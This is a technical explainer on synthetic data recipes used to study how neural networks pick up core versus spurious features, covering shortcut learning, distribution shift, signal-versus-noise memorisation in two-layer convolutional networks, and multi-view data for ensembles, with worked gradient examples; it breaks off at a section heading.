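# Synthetic Data Models for Studying Generalisation and Distribution Shift in Neural Networks

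## What is a synthetic data model, and how is one built?

A synthetic data model is a stated random recipe for producing inputs and labels. Whoever writes the recipe knows which parts of each input predict the label, how reliably they do so, and which parts are noise. Researchers use these recipes to study how neural networks learn: they generate a dataset, train a network on it and examine what the network has picked up, then change the recipe and look for what fails. Some of the datasets are lists of vectors with two or three meaningful components; others are images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. (Examples generated to enlarge a training set also go by the name of synthetic data, but they are a different subject.)

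Errors made by real classifiers created the need for such recipes. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, identify objects mainly by texture, whereas people identify them by shape. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hairless cat, whose wrinkly skin resembles an elephant's. A classifier that relies on texture may label the cat an elephant. The same classifier does well on ordinary test photographs, where texture and shape nearly always point to the same label, so its test score does not reveal this reliance on texture.

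### Why natural datasets leave the question open

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that has to tell white swans from bears. The network can classify most pictures correctly by colour alone, but not those of polar bears, while shape is enough to classify almost all pictures. If polar bears are rare, a network that uses colour will have nearly the same accuracy as one that uses shape, so we can't tell from accuracy which feature a network uses.

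In this literature, a feature is a pattern in the input, such as colour or shape, that a network can detect and use. It is often a fixed vector. Natural inputs contain a wide range of features, some useful for the task and others not. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) therefore used synthetic data in *What shapes feature representations?* so that they could set the relevance of each feature directly.

Testing a classifier on collected exceptions, such as polar bears, helps only partly, because pictures of polar bears also differ from pictures of brown bears in background and lighting. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) raises this problem for real image datasets, where one group of examples may, for instance, contain more wrong labels than another. In the paper's synthetic data, the groups differ only in the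 label and one other attribute, so any difference in error between groups must come from that difference.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) attributes the popularity of half-artificial datasets, such as handwritten digits in chosen colours, to the lack of a general and rigorous definition of a feature. The word "shortcut" also has no single agreed definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, count three meanings in use: a feature that gives high accuracy until the data shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small deliberate changes to the input can disturb.

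The designer of a synthetic data model decides which features are core and which are spurious. A core feature has the same relation to the label in training and test data. A spurious feature predicts the label in training but not, or not in the same way, after the shift. Any part of the input that is independent of the label is noise. In the standard illustration, most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, and the animal's shape is core while the background is spurious. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) calls core features "invariant" and defines them as the features used by the classifier with the lowest worst-case error across the distributions that might come up at test time. These definitions depend only on the data. The definition that Li and colleagues propose also depends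 on a trained classifier, since it calls one feature a shortcut relative to another when the classifier wrongly follows it where the two conflict. Under that definition, the same background can be a shortcut for one network but not for another.

### Training, generalisation and shift

A neural network is a function f with adjustable numbers called weights. When there are two classes, with label y equal to 1 or −1, the sign of the output f(x) is the prediction, so the product y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. This product, the margin, measures how far the output lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, f(x) = 0. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, often the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), which is large when the margin is negative and falls towards zero as the margin grows.

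Gradient descent reduces the average loss over the training examples in small steps. Each step computes how the loss would change with each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with a small random batch of examples instead of the full set. The worse the classifier currently does on an example, the more that example influences the update. With the logistic loss, each example's contribution is scaled by 1/(1 + exp(margin)), which is one half when the output is zero, close to one when the example is badly misclassified, and close to zero when it is classified correctly by a large margin.

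A network generalises if its loss is also low on new examples, which depends on where those examples come from. If they come from the distribution that produced the training data, the only gap is between the finite training sample and that distribution. If they come from a different distribution, there is a distribution shift. Statisticians commonly divide such shifts into changes in the inputs alone, changes in how common each label is, and changes in the relation between input and label. A finer division is more useful for studying features, and *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) provides one. The paper describes each input by attributes, such as shape and colour, one of which is the label. A shift changes how often the combinations of attributes occur, but not the process that turns a given combination into an image.

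Wiles and colleagues use three shifts as building blocks and illustrate them with ellipses, hearts and squares in red, green or blue, where the task is to name the shape. Under a spurious correlation, most ellipses in the training set are blue and most hearts red, but this correlation is absent from the test set. Under low-data drift, the training set has only a handful of red shapes. Under an unseen data shift, it has none, but it has at least two other colours, so a network could still learn that colour does not matter. The designer of a synthetic data model can ensure that only the mix of attributes changes by keeping the rest of the generating process fixed, whereas for photographs from a new hospital this has to be assumed.

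### The recipe

Building a dataset takes four steps. First, the designer draws a label. Second, they add features, having chosen how large each one is, how often it appears and how often it agrees with the label. Third, they add noise. Finally, they state which of these settings will differ at test time.

In a simple synthetic dataset, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = (3s, 0.5y, noise). The second part of the input, 0.5y, is the core feature, and its sign always gives the label. The first part, 3s, is the spurious feature. Its sign s equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise. In a training set of 500 examples, about 450 therefore belong to the majority group, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and about 50 belong to the minority group, in which it disagrees.

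The noise fills another 10,000 coordinates with independent normal draws of standard deviation 0.1. Each draw is small, but together they make a vector of length about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, much longer than either feature. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the length of the feature vector divided by the typical length of the noise vector, is 0.3 for the spurious feature and 0.05 for the core feature. The noise also has far more coordinates than there are examples, so the noise vectors of any two examples are nearly at right angles. A classifier can therefore use each training example's own noise to assign it the right label, which is called noise memorisation and does not help it classify new examples. The last step adds the shift by changing only the probability that s agrees with y, which is 0.9 in training and some other value at test time.

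Without the noise and with every number doubled, the example is a case of the simplest task that Nagarajan and colleagues study. In that task, the core feature equals y, and the spurious feature equals B times y with probability p and −B times y otherwise. Here B is 6 and p is 0.9. The layout with a core part, a spurious part and noise coordinates comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who scatter the core and spurious values around 1 or −1 instead of fixing them.

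That scatter affects how a result can be interpreted. In their first synthetic dataset, Sagawa and colleagues give the core and the spurious feature 100 coordinates each, with a variance of 100 around the core values and 1 around the spurious ones. The best guess from the core coordinates alone is then right about 84% of the time, while the spurious coordinates identify their attribute almost perfectly, and this attribute matches the label in 90% of the training data. Using the spurious feature is therefore sensible given the information available to the classifier. To rule out this explanation and others like it, Nagarajan and colleagues set constraints on what they call easy-to-learn tasks. The core feature must predict the label perfectly, and its distribution must not change between domains. The spurious feature must take only two values in training and must be independent of the core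 feature given the label. The two features must also appear side by side in the input, with no scrambling that a network would first have to undo. If a network still relies on the spurious feature, the cause must be more basic than the difficulty of the task. The three-part dataset satisfies all of these constraints.

Other designers deliberately avoid aligning any feature with a single coordinate. Shah and colleagues randomly rotate their 50-dimensional synthetic data, and Hermann and colleagues place each feature along its own random direction in 100 dimensions.

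### Inputs made of patches

Much of the theory uses inputs that imitate images more closely. Only some patches of an image are relevant to its label, and *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) models this with two patches of d numbers each. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a Gaussian noise vector ξ orthogonal to a fixed signal vector μ. One patch, chosen at random, contains y·μ, and the other contains ξ. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the length of ξ is close to σ√d when d is large, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is ‖μ‖/(σ√d).

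The network used with these inputs has two layers. The first consists of filters, each a vector w of the same length as a patch. For each filter, the network takes the inner product of w with each patch, applies an activation function that turns negative values into zero, and adds the results. Every filter is applied to every patch, so the signal's position doesn't affect the output. The second layer is fixed. It assigns half the filters to label 1 and half to label −1, and subtracts the second group's average from the first's. The output is f(x) = F₊(x) − F₋(x), where each F is the average over its m filters of σ(⟨w, x₁⟩) + σ(⟨w, x₂⟩), and σ now stands for the activation. Cao and colleagues use max(0, z) raised to a power above 2. The network is small enough for proofs, but it is nonlinear and learns its own filters, which theories of linear models cannot cover.

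Later recipes relax these assumptions. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) flips some of the labels at random, lets the noise overlap with the signal direction and uses the common ReLU activation, max(0, z). *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) starts from evidence that the noise in real datasets differs between classes, and multiplies the noise patch by a matrix that depends on the label. The patch is then no longer strictly noise, because its spread carries information about the class.

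### Size, frequency, reliability and complexity

It is easy to say that one feature is "more predictive" or "easier" than another and to mean any of four things.

| Property | What it describes | Spurious feature, 3s | Core feature, 0.5y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Length of the feature's vector in the input | 3 | 0.5 |
| Frequency | Share of examples that contain the feature | All | All |
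| Reliability | How often the feature points to the right label when present | 90% in training | 100% |
| Complexity | How intricate a decision boundary the feature requires | One threshold | One threshold |

Repeating a feature makes it larger, just as making it brighter or louder does. Repeating it in k coordinates multiplies its length by √k, so Hermann and colleagues treat repetition and magnitude as one setting, which they call amplification. In their image experiments, amplification is the number of pixels an object covers.

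When a feature is absent from some inputs, its frequency and reliability can vary independently. For example, a marking might appear on only 5% of the animals of two species but always identify the species correctly. A classifier that uses the marking when it is present and guesses otherwise is right 52.5% of the time. A marking that appears on every animal but is right only 52.5% of the time gives the same overall accuracy, even though it is far less reliable.

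Hermann and colleagues call a feature's reliability its "predictivity". They draw two hidden values from normal distributions centred at μ or −μ, depending on the class, and choose μ so that the sign of each value matches the label with the desired probability. For a probability of 90%, μ is about 1.28. They set size and complexity separately, as two aspects of "availability", their term for whatever makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity would justify. They object that an earlier theoretical notion of feature "strength" conflated predictivity and availability. Varying only one of them at a time can show which one a network responds to.

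Complexity has no single agreed measure. Shah and colleagues count the straight cuts needed to separate the classes along a feature. A simple feature needs one cut, and a feature along which the classes alternate in k slabs needs k − 1. Hermann and colleagues pass the feature through random nonlinear layers, and complexity grows with the number of layers a network would have to invert. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, work with sequences of ten symbols and measure how many bits it takes to encode the presence of a feature, given what a trained model represents. Over their 200,000 training examples, it takes about 280 bits to encode whether the symbol 1 occurs anywhere and about 250,000 to encode whether any two neighbouring symbols are the same. Unlike the slab count, which is exact but limited to features built from slabs, the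 bit count applies to any feature, though it depends on the model used to compute it.

### Two opposite meanings of "strong"

"Strong feature" can mean different things in different papers. In *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Wen and Li (2022) call features strong if they are large or appear often, and weak if they are small or rare. Their theory uses data with two orthogonal feature vectors, one much longer than the other, but they say the analysis would also apply if the vectors had equal lengths and appeared with different frequencies. This is a good reason to use one word for both size and frequency, but strength in this sense does not indicate which feature will still predict the label after a distribution shift.

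Jha and colleagues use the words almost the other way round. Their strong feature is the general feature that the designer wants the model to learn, and it determines the label perfectly. Their weak feature is superficial, easy to extract and only usually right. In the three-part dataset, Wen and Li would call the spurious feature strong and the core feature weak, whereas Jha and colleagues would call the spurious feature weak. "The network learned only the strong feature" would therefore describe a failure in Wen and Li's paper and a success in Jha and colleagues' paper. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) uses "weak" and "strong" to describe networks instead of features. Its weak network is linear, and its strong network has two layers with ReLU activation.

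Wen and Li's usage is more practical for comparing recipes because size and frequency depend only on the training data. The terms "core" and "spurious" can then describe what happens under the shift, and each of the four combinations has a name.

### How to find out which feature a network uses

Because the designer controls how the data are generated, they can make test sets that would never occur in natural data. The most direct kind reverses a feature's relationship to the class. Nagarajan and colleagues add a two-valued "background colour" to images of handwritten digits. The colour agrees with the class more often than not in training but always disagrees with it in the test set, so any reliance on colour lowers test accuracy.

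Randomising a feature is gentler and more exact. In each test input, Shah and colleagues replace the coordinates that hold the feature with the same coordinates from another input drawn at random. The feature keeps its usual values but loses its connection to the label. They call the resulting score the randomised accuracy, and compute it once with the feature randomised and once with everything else randomised. The classifier uses only that feature if the first score falls to 50%, which shows that it needs the feature, and the second matches the original accuracy, which shows that it needs nothing else. Shah and colleagues also compare the raw outputs, because two classifiers can have the same accuracy but different confidence.

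Researchers can also remove or replace a feature to test whether a model's behaviour depends on it. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature in their synthetic data with noise centred on zero, to test whether the errors they saw on minority groups would persist without it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) keeps the spurious part and replaces the core part with an independent one, like swapping the boat in a photograph for a truck while leaving the background unchanged. If the output still tracks the original label, the information must have come through the background.

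A single average can hide the pattern of errors, so several designs split the test set. Sagawa and colleagues compute the error for each combination of label and spurious attribute and report the highest. Jha and colleagues use four sets of 10,000 examples, with both features present, neither, only the weak one or only the strong one (as they define these terms). A model that predicts 1 whenever the superficial feature is present scores well on "both" and "neither" and badly on the other two, and different wrong rules produce different patterns of errors. Li and colleagues use pairs of examples that share one feature and differ in the other. They compute a shortcut bias between 0 and 1 by comparing how often the classifier gives such pairs the same label with how often it should.

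None of these numbers alone shows that a network is at fault. When the core feature is imperfect, or when the two features are correlated within a class, the best possible classifier for the training distribution also uses the spurious feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves a trade-off of this kind between reliance on the spurious feature and ordinary test loss. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure bias relative to the statistically optimal classifier. They record the network's decisions at 900 points on a grid covering the combinations of the two hidden values, and measure how much more closely those decisions follow the spurious feature than the core feature. They then subtract the same measurement for the optimal classifier.

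Because the feature vectors in a synthetic data model are known, researchers can examine what a network has learned inside its filters as well as measure its test performance. In the two-patch setting, each gradient step changes a filter only by adding a multiple of the signal vector μ and a multiple of each training example's noise vector ξᵢ. After any number of steps, a filter is therefore its random starting value plus a signal part and one noise part per example. Cao and colleagues track the coefficients of these parts through training. The signal coefficient is approximately the inner product of the filter with μ and measures how far the filter has learned the signal, while the coefficient for ξᵢ measures how far it has memorised example i. When the signal coefficients are large and the noise coefficients are small, both training and test loss are low. When the sizes are reversed, training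 loss is just as low but test loss is high. This measurement is not available for a photograph of a cow, because there is no vector μ to project onto.

### One gradient step, worked through

The three-part dataset is simple enough to do this by hand. Suppose a linear classifier, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, starts with all its weights at zero. Its output is zero for every example, so each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by one half, and one full-batch gradient step of size 1 sets w to half the average of y·x over the 500 training examples.

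For the spurious feature, the average of y times 3s is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4, and the weight is half that, 1.2. For the core feature, the average of y times 0.5y is 0.5, so the weight is 0.25. The noise weights are half the average of 500 noise vectors with random signs. These vectors largely cancel, so the noise weights form a vector of length about 0.22.

On a new example, the spurious feature adds 1.2 × 3s = 3.6s to the output, the core feature adds 0.25 × 0.5y = 0.125y, and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The spurious term is so much larger than the other two that the prediction is always the sign of s, which explains the test results.

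| Test set | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| s agrees with y 90% of the time, as in training | about 90% |
| s random | about 50% |
| s agrees with y 10% of the time | about 10% |
| Core feature randomised, s as in training | about 90% |
| Spurious feature set to zero | almost 100% |

By the standard of Shah and colleagues, this classifier relies only on the spurious feature, and its shortcut bias on the scale of Li and colleagues is 1, the maximum. In the last row, where the spurious feature is removed, the core feature's 0.125 is more than five times the typical noise and decides nearly every case correctly. The classifier has therefore learned the core feature but doesn't act on it while the spurious feature is present. Randomisation tests which features a network uses, and removal tests which it could use, so a study that ran only one of these tests would describe this classifier incompletely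 or wrongly.

The arithmetic also shows how the four properties differ in their effect. Suppose a feature has size a, appears in a share q of the examples, and points to the right label with probability r when it appears. After the first step it contributes a² × q × (2r − 1)/2 to the output of an example that contains it. Size is squared because it affects both the weight the feature gains and the output that weight produces. Frequency and reliability affect only the weight. For the core feature to outweigh the spurious feature on minority examples, it would need a size of about 2.7, more than five times its actual size, or the spurious feature's reliability would have to fall from 90% to about 51%. Complexity does not appear in the formula, but it also matters. If a feature takes the value 0 for one class and 1 or −1 with equal chance for the other, the average of y times the feature is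 zero, and a linear classifier gives it no weight, however large, frequent and reliable it is.

After one step, the classifier has also begun to memorise its training examples. On each one, the noise weights contribute about 0.1 towards the correct label, because that example's own noise vector, of squared length 100, is one of the 500 in the average. The core feature, the only one that will survive the shift, contributes only slightly more, at 0.125. The ratio of the core contribution to the noise contribution, 1.25, equals the number of training examples times the square of the core feature's SNR. Neither contribution is nearly large enough to correct the 50 minority examples, which are all still misclassified. Because the majority examples now contribute very little to the gradient, those 50 supply most of it from the second step on.

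## When does a network learn the signal, and when does it memorise the noise?

After one gradient step, the linear classifier trained on the three-part dataset had already begun to memorise. If training continues until the loss is close to zero, the classifier may fit the training data mainly through the feature or mainly through the noise. Cao and colleagues determined which happens when a nonlinear network learns from their two-patch data, where one patch holds the label times a fixed signal vector, y·μ, and the other holds Gaussian noise ξ.

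The signal appears in every example and the labels are clean, so a classifier that responds only to μ makes no errors. But if each patch has more coordinates than there are training examples (d > n), a classifier can also fit the training set perfectly by memorising only the noise.

Overfitting here means that a network with more weights than training examples reaches a training loss of nearly zero. It is benign if the test error is close to the lowest that any classifier could achieve, and harmful if the test error stays above that level by some fixed amount. In some problems, a near-perfect fit is necessary. Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, show that whether it is necessary or harmful depends on the prior, the distribution from which the true parameters are drawn. When the prior is uninformative, the best predictions require a near-perfect fit to noisy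 data, but when it encodes a simple structure, such as a few parameters that matter and many that hardly do, overfitting is harmful. In the two-patch model, a single direction determines every label, so memorisation is at best harmless.

### How the signal and the noise compete

For a filter w assigned to label 1, the split into a starting value, a signal part and one noise part per training example is

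w = w₀ + γ·μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ·ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²

This is the signal-noise decomposition, in which w₀ is the random starting value, γ the signal coefficient and ρᵢ the noise coefficient for example i. All the coefficients start at zero. With m filters per label, step size η and the activation max(0, z)^q, one step changes them as follows:

- γ rises by (η/nm) · ‖μ‖² · Σᵢ gᵢ · q · max(0, ⟨w, yᵢμ⟩)^(q−1)
- ρᵢ rises by (η/nm) · ‖ξᵢ‖² · gᵢ · q · max(0, ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩)^(q−1), if example i has label 1

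The logistic loss weights each example by gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(marginᵢ)). For examples with label −1, ρᵢ falls instead, but not far, because the activation is zero once the filter's inner product with ξᵢ is negative.

The signal has an advantage because all the training examples share μ, so its update sums over them, whereas each noise vector occurs in only one example. If ξᵢ is longer than μ, that favours the noise, because a longer vector gets larger updates and starts with a larger inner product with the random filter.

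The weights start out small, so at first every output is near zero and every gᵢ is about one half. During this period, the signal and the noise follow the same kind of equation. For q = 3, a quantity a grows at a rate k·a², with solution a(t) = a₀/(1 − k·a₀·t). It changes little for a long time, then rises sharply near the take-off time 1/(k·a₀). For the signal, a₀ is proportional to ‖μ‖ and k to ‖μ‖², so the take-off time is proportional to 1/‖μ‖³. For a noise vector, whose length is about σ√d, a₀ is proportional to σ√d and k to σ²d/n, so the take-off time is proportional to n/(σ√d)³. The ratio of the noise's take-off time to the signal's is therefore proportional to n·SNR³, or to n·SNR^q for general q > 2.

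Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and q is 3. At an SNR of 0.2, each noise vector is five times as long as μ, and this difference alone would make the noise take off 5³ = 125 times sooner. But the signal appears in all 1,000 examples and each noise vector in only one, so the signal takes off 1,000/125 = 8 times sooner. At an SNR of 0.05, each noise vector is 20 times as long as μ, which alone would make the noise take off 20³ = 8,000 times sooner. n·SNR³ is then 0.125, so the noise takes off 8 times sooner than the signal.

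The early growth rates decide the outcome because the slower coefficient hardly changes before the faster one takes off. In the simplified equation, if the slower coefficient needs eight times as long to take off, it has grown by only a seventh when the faster one does. The margins then increase, every gᵢ falls towards zero, and little gradient remains to move the slower coefficient.

The proof by Cao and colleagues follows these two stages. In the first, the gᵢ stay above a constant and a large gap opens between the signal and noise coefficients. In the second, if the signal coefficients are larger, gradient descent approaches a reference network that differs from the starting one only along μ, until the loss falls below any chosen target. The noise coefficients stay small throughout. Most earlier theory of overfitting in neural networks assumed that the weights stay close to their starting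 values, where a network behaves almost like a linear model. This proof allows the weights to move much further.

### The threshold

Cao and colleagues prove a positive and a negative theorem. Both assume small random starting weights, a small step size and a very large dimension d, and hold with probability at least 1 − 1/d.

- **Positive:** if n·SNR^q is large enough, the training loss falls below any chosen ε. For each label, at least one filter has a signal coefficient of constant size, while every noise coefficient stays at about the scale of the initial inner products. The test loss is at most 6ε + exp(−n²).
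- **Negative:** if n·SNR^q is small enough, the training loss again falls below ε, but now some filter has memorised each training example and no filter has learned much of the signal. The test loss stays at a constant level, however small the training loss.

Neither theorem covers the thin band between the two regimes. The training loss is equally low on both sides of the band, so it can't be used to tell which kind of overfitting has occurred.

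The values 8 and 0.125 are not proven to fall in the two regimes. The full proof of the positive theorem requires n·SNR^q to exceed 2^(2q+6) (4,096 when q = 3) multiplied by two logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant. Only the scaling is meaningful. When q = 3, a network needs about eight times as many examples if the SNR is halved.

The term "benign overfitting" also overstates what happens in the positive case. With clean labels, the network can fit every training example without memorisation, and it does not memorise. A stricter test has to include examples with wrong labels.

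### Ordinary ReLU and wrong labels

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, using ordinary ReLU, noise that can overlap with the signal, and labels flipped with a small probability p.

The earlier argument does not work for ReLU. With q above 2, a filter that starts with a slightly larger inner product grows faster, so a few filters come to dominate. ReLU has a slope of one wherever it is active, so all active filters learn at the same speed. Kou and colleagues instead show that a filter that is active on an example's noise patch stays active on it throughout training. Each step then raises the signal coefficient and the sum of the noise coefficients in a nearly fixed ratio of ‖μ‖² to σ²d, which is SNR², so the network learns the signal and memorises the noise simultaneously throughout training.

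Whether this does harm depends on what happens on new examples, and a rough calculation gives the threshold. By the end of training, each example's noise coefficient is of roughly constant size, so their sum is about n and the signal coefficient is about n·SNR². On a new example, the memorised vectors overlap only slightly with the new noise, in random directions, and together contribute an amount of order √(n/d). The square of the ratio between the signal's contribution and this random amount is

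n·d·SNR⁴ = n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d).

Kou and colleagues prove that if this quantity is above a constant, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cσ⁴d)), where C is another constant and p is the lowest error possible with flipped labels. If it is below a smaller constant, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

We can check the calculation on the three-part dataset. Its core feature has an SNR of 0.05, and there are 500 examples and 10,000 noise coordinates, so n·d·SNR⁴ is about 31. The square root is 5.6, which matches the factor by which the core term exceeded the typical noise on a new example after one gradient step.

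This is benign overfitting in the full sense. Kou and colleagues require a dimension large enough to keep n·SNR² below one. The signal coefficient is then smaller than a typical noise coefficient, so the network fits its training examples mainly through their noise. It still classifies new examples well because the memorised noise largely cancels on those examples, while the signal remains.

Flipped labels could prevent this, since each one pushes the signal coefficient in the wrong direction, and they would outweigh the clean examples if their gᵢ were much larger. But when an example's margin falls behind the others, its larger gᵢ makes its noise coefficient grow faster until the margin catches up. Kou and colleagues prove that the margins of any two training examples therefore never differ by more than a constant, which allows the clean majority to outweigh the flipped labels. Networks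 can similarly memorise the minority examples of a spurious correlation, and a student network can memorise the wrong labels it copies from its teacher.

In a simulation with 20 training examples, 10% label flips, d = 100 and a signal of length 5, the test error reached the optimum of 0.1 while the training loss went to zero. The largest and smallest margins never differed by more than 6. The theorem requires a dimension well above n², which is 400 here, so its conditions are stricter than necessary for this example.

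### The activation moves the boundary

*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) analyses the remaining case between these, the squared activation (q = 2). Here both kinds of coefficient grow exponentially at first, the signal at a rate proportional to ‖μ‖² and each noise vector at a rate proportional to σ²d/n. The ratio of these rates is n·SNR². When this ratio is small, plain gradient descent drives the training loss to zero but has a test error of at least 0.24.

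The table compares the three activations for 1,000 training examples, ignoring all constants and logarithms. The ReLU row assumes a dimension of one million.

| Activation | Quantity that must be large | SNR at which it equals 1 | Its value at an SNR of 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| max(0, z)³ | n·SNR³ | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| max(0, z)² | n·SNR² | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| max(0, z) | n·d·SNR⁴ | 0.006 | 160 |

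Going by the scaling alone, an SNR of 0.02 would lead to harmful overfitting with the cubic and squared activations but benign overfitting with ReLU. An activation with a higher power amplifies a small early advantage until it is decisive, and at a low SNR the noise has that advantage. With ReLU, the signal always receives its share of the updates. Whether overfitting is harmful therefore depends on the network as well as the SNR of the dataset.

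*Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) makes a similar point about classifiers trained on inputs combined from several sources. The paper defines an effective SNR for the fitted classifier, which compares how much signal the classifier retains with how much irrelevant variation contaminates it. Adding a source can make the label easier to predict in principle but still lower the effective SNR, so a classifier that fits its training data perfectly predicts new data less accurately.

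The training method also matters. Huang and colleagues studied gradient descent with fresh label flips, in which each training label is reversed with a small probability at every step. If the network has already memorised an example when its label is flipped, the margin becomes strongly negative, gᵢ is close to one, and the step pushes the noise coefficient back down. The signal coefficient averages over all the examples, so a few flips hardly slow its growth. The noise coefficients eventually fluctuate around a constant level while the signal coefficient keeps growing exponentially. Huang and colleagues prove that the test error is then at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²), on the same data that plain gradient descent fails to learn. The training loss never becomes small, and the network needs more steps when n·SNR² is lower.

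Their simulation used 200 training examples, 2,000 dimensions, a signal of length 2 and noise of standard deviation 0.5. Plain gradient descent reached a training loss near zero but memorised the noise and did poorly on the test set. When labels were flipped with probability 0.1, the training loss hovered around 0.5 and test accuracy rose steadily. In these settings n·SNR² is 1.6, slightly above one, yet plain gradient descent still memorised the noise, which shows that the hidden constants matter. The success of label flipping also means that the threshold for plain gradient descent does not limit what can be learned from the data. Plain gradient descent stopped learning the signal once fitting the noise had brought the loss down.

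### Which other assumptions are necessary?

In all of these datasets, a linear classifier could in principle do as well as the network. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) studies data for which this is impossible. The signal patch is built from two perpendicular vectors a and b. It is a + b or −a − b when the true label is 1, and a − b or −a + b when it is −1. The noise is orthogonal to both vectors. Reversing the sign of the whole input leaves the label unchanged, so every linear classifier is right exactly half the time. A ReLU network can use different filters for the different signal vectors. Meng and colleagues prove that, with label flips included, the same quantity, n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d), determines whether the network's overfitting is benign or harmful. They note that the condition also matches earlier results for linear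 logistic regression on much simpler data. The theorem requires an angle of more than 60 degrees between a + b and a − b, and a further result covers much smaller angles.

All the patch-model results so far, including those of Meng and colleagues, keep the output layer fixed. Shang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization Matters*, train both layers of a ReLU network and find that the starting scale of the output layer is crucial. If it is large, training proceeds much as it does with a fixed output layer, so the earlier results are a reasonable guide in that case, but not for every starting scale. The starting scale of the filters matters too. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) applies the signal-noise decomposition to a privacy-preserving form of gradient descent. Its proof that memorisation dominates under ordinary gradient descent requires a low SNR and a lower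 bound on the filters' starting scale.

The noise in all these models is independent of the label. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* uses noise that depends on the class, so a network that memorises a noise patch may also learn something about the class. A large noise coefficient is then no longer clear evidence that the network learned nothing useful from the noise.

The least realistic assumption is the very high dimension d. For q = 3, Cao and colleagues require d to grow like m⁴n⁴. With 1,000 examples, n⁴ alone is a trillion, whereas a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Kou and colleagues reduce the requirement to roughly n², or a million for the same sample, and do not need a polynomial upper limit on the number of filters. The high dimension keeps the noise vectors nearly at right angles to one another, so memorising one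 example barely affects the output on another.

Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, show that benign overfitting does not require high dimension, though they use a different model from the patch model. Their inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of fixed dimension, and some neurons start out active only on small caps of that sphere, which shrink as the sample grows. Training then produces a smooth overall fit plus narrow spikes that absorb the errors at individual training points. Because the spikes cover so little of the sphere, they rarely affect a new input, and the excess test error vanishes as the sample grows. The theorem shows that benign overfitting is possible in low dimension, but it does not imply that ordinary training achieves it, because standard random initialisation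 does not confine neurons to caps in this way.

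## Why do identical networks learn different features, and why do ensembles help?

The two-patch data contain a single signal, so networks with different random starting weights can differ in how much of it they learn, but not in which feature they learn. In a photograph, by contrast, a classifier can recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows, and any one of these is usually enough. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, use this redundancy to explain why ensembles work.

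An ensemble here is a plain average of the outputs of several networks that share an architecture, training set and training algorithm, and differ only in their random seed. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, averaging ten such networks can raise test accuracy by about five percentage points. The source of this gain is not obvious, because all ten networks classify the training images essentially perfectly and their test accuracies typically vary by only a few tenths of a point. Part of the gain survives knowledge distillation, in which one new network of the original size learns to reproduce the ensemble's outputs on the same training images, so the ensemble's size cannot be the whole explanation. A single network can therefore represent a better solution than the one it reaches by training on the labels.

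### Four features and two classes

In multi-view data, most examples contain several features, each sufficient to identify the class. In Allen-Zhu and Li's introductory example, class 1 has features v₁ and v₂, and class 2 has features v₃ and v₄. In each class, 80% of examples contain both of the class's features at weight 1, 10% contain only the first, and 10% contain only the second. Every example also contains one feature of the other class at weight 0.1, as when a car's headlight looks slightly like a cat's eye.

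Gradient descent quickly picks up one feature per class, say v₁ and v₃. These two are enough to classify 90% of the training examples, namely the 80% with both features and the 10% with only the learned one. Once the margins on these examples are large, the network memorises the remaining 10% through their noise, which gives it 100% training accuracy but only 90% test accuracy. (With only two classes, a network would get some of the remaining 10% right by luck, which the example ignores.)

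The percentages are only illustrative, since 10% of the examples in a large dataset might well be enough to learn the missing feature. In the theorem, single-view examples, which have only one full-strength feature of their class, are much scarcer. In its main version, a training set with k classes contains about k^1.2 of them. With 1,000 classes, that is about four per class, and only about half of those show the feature that the network missed.

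### How the random start decides which feature wins

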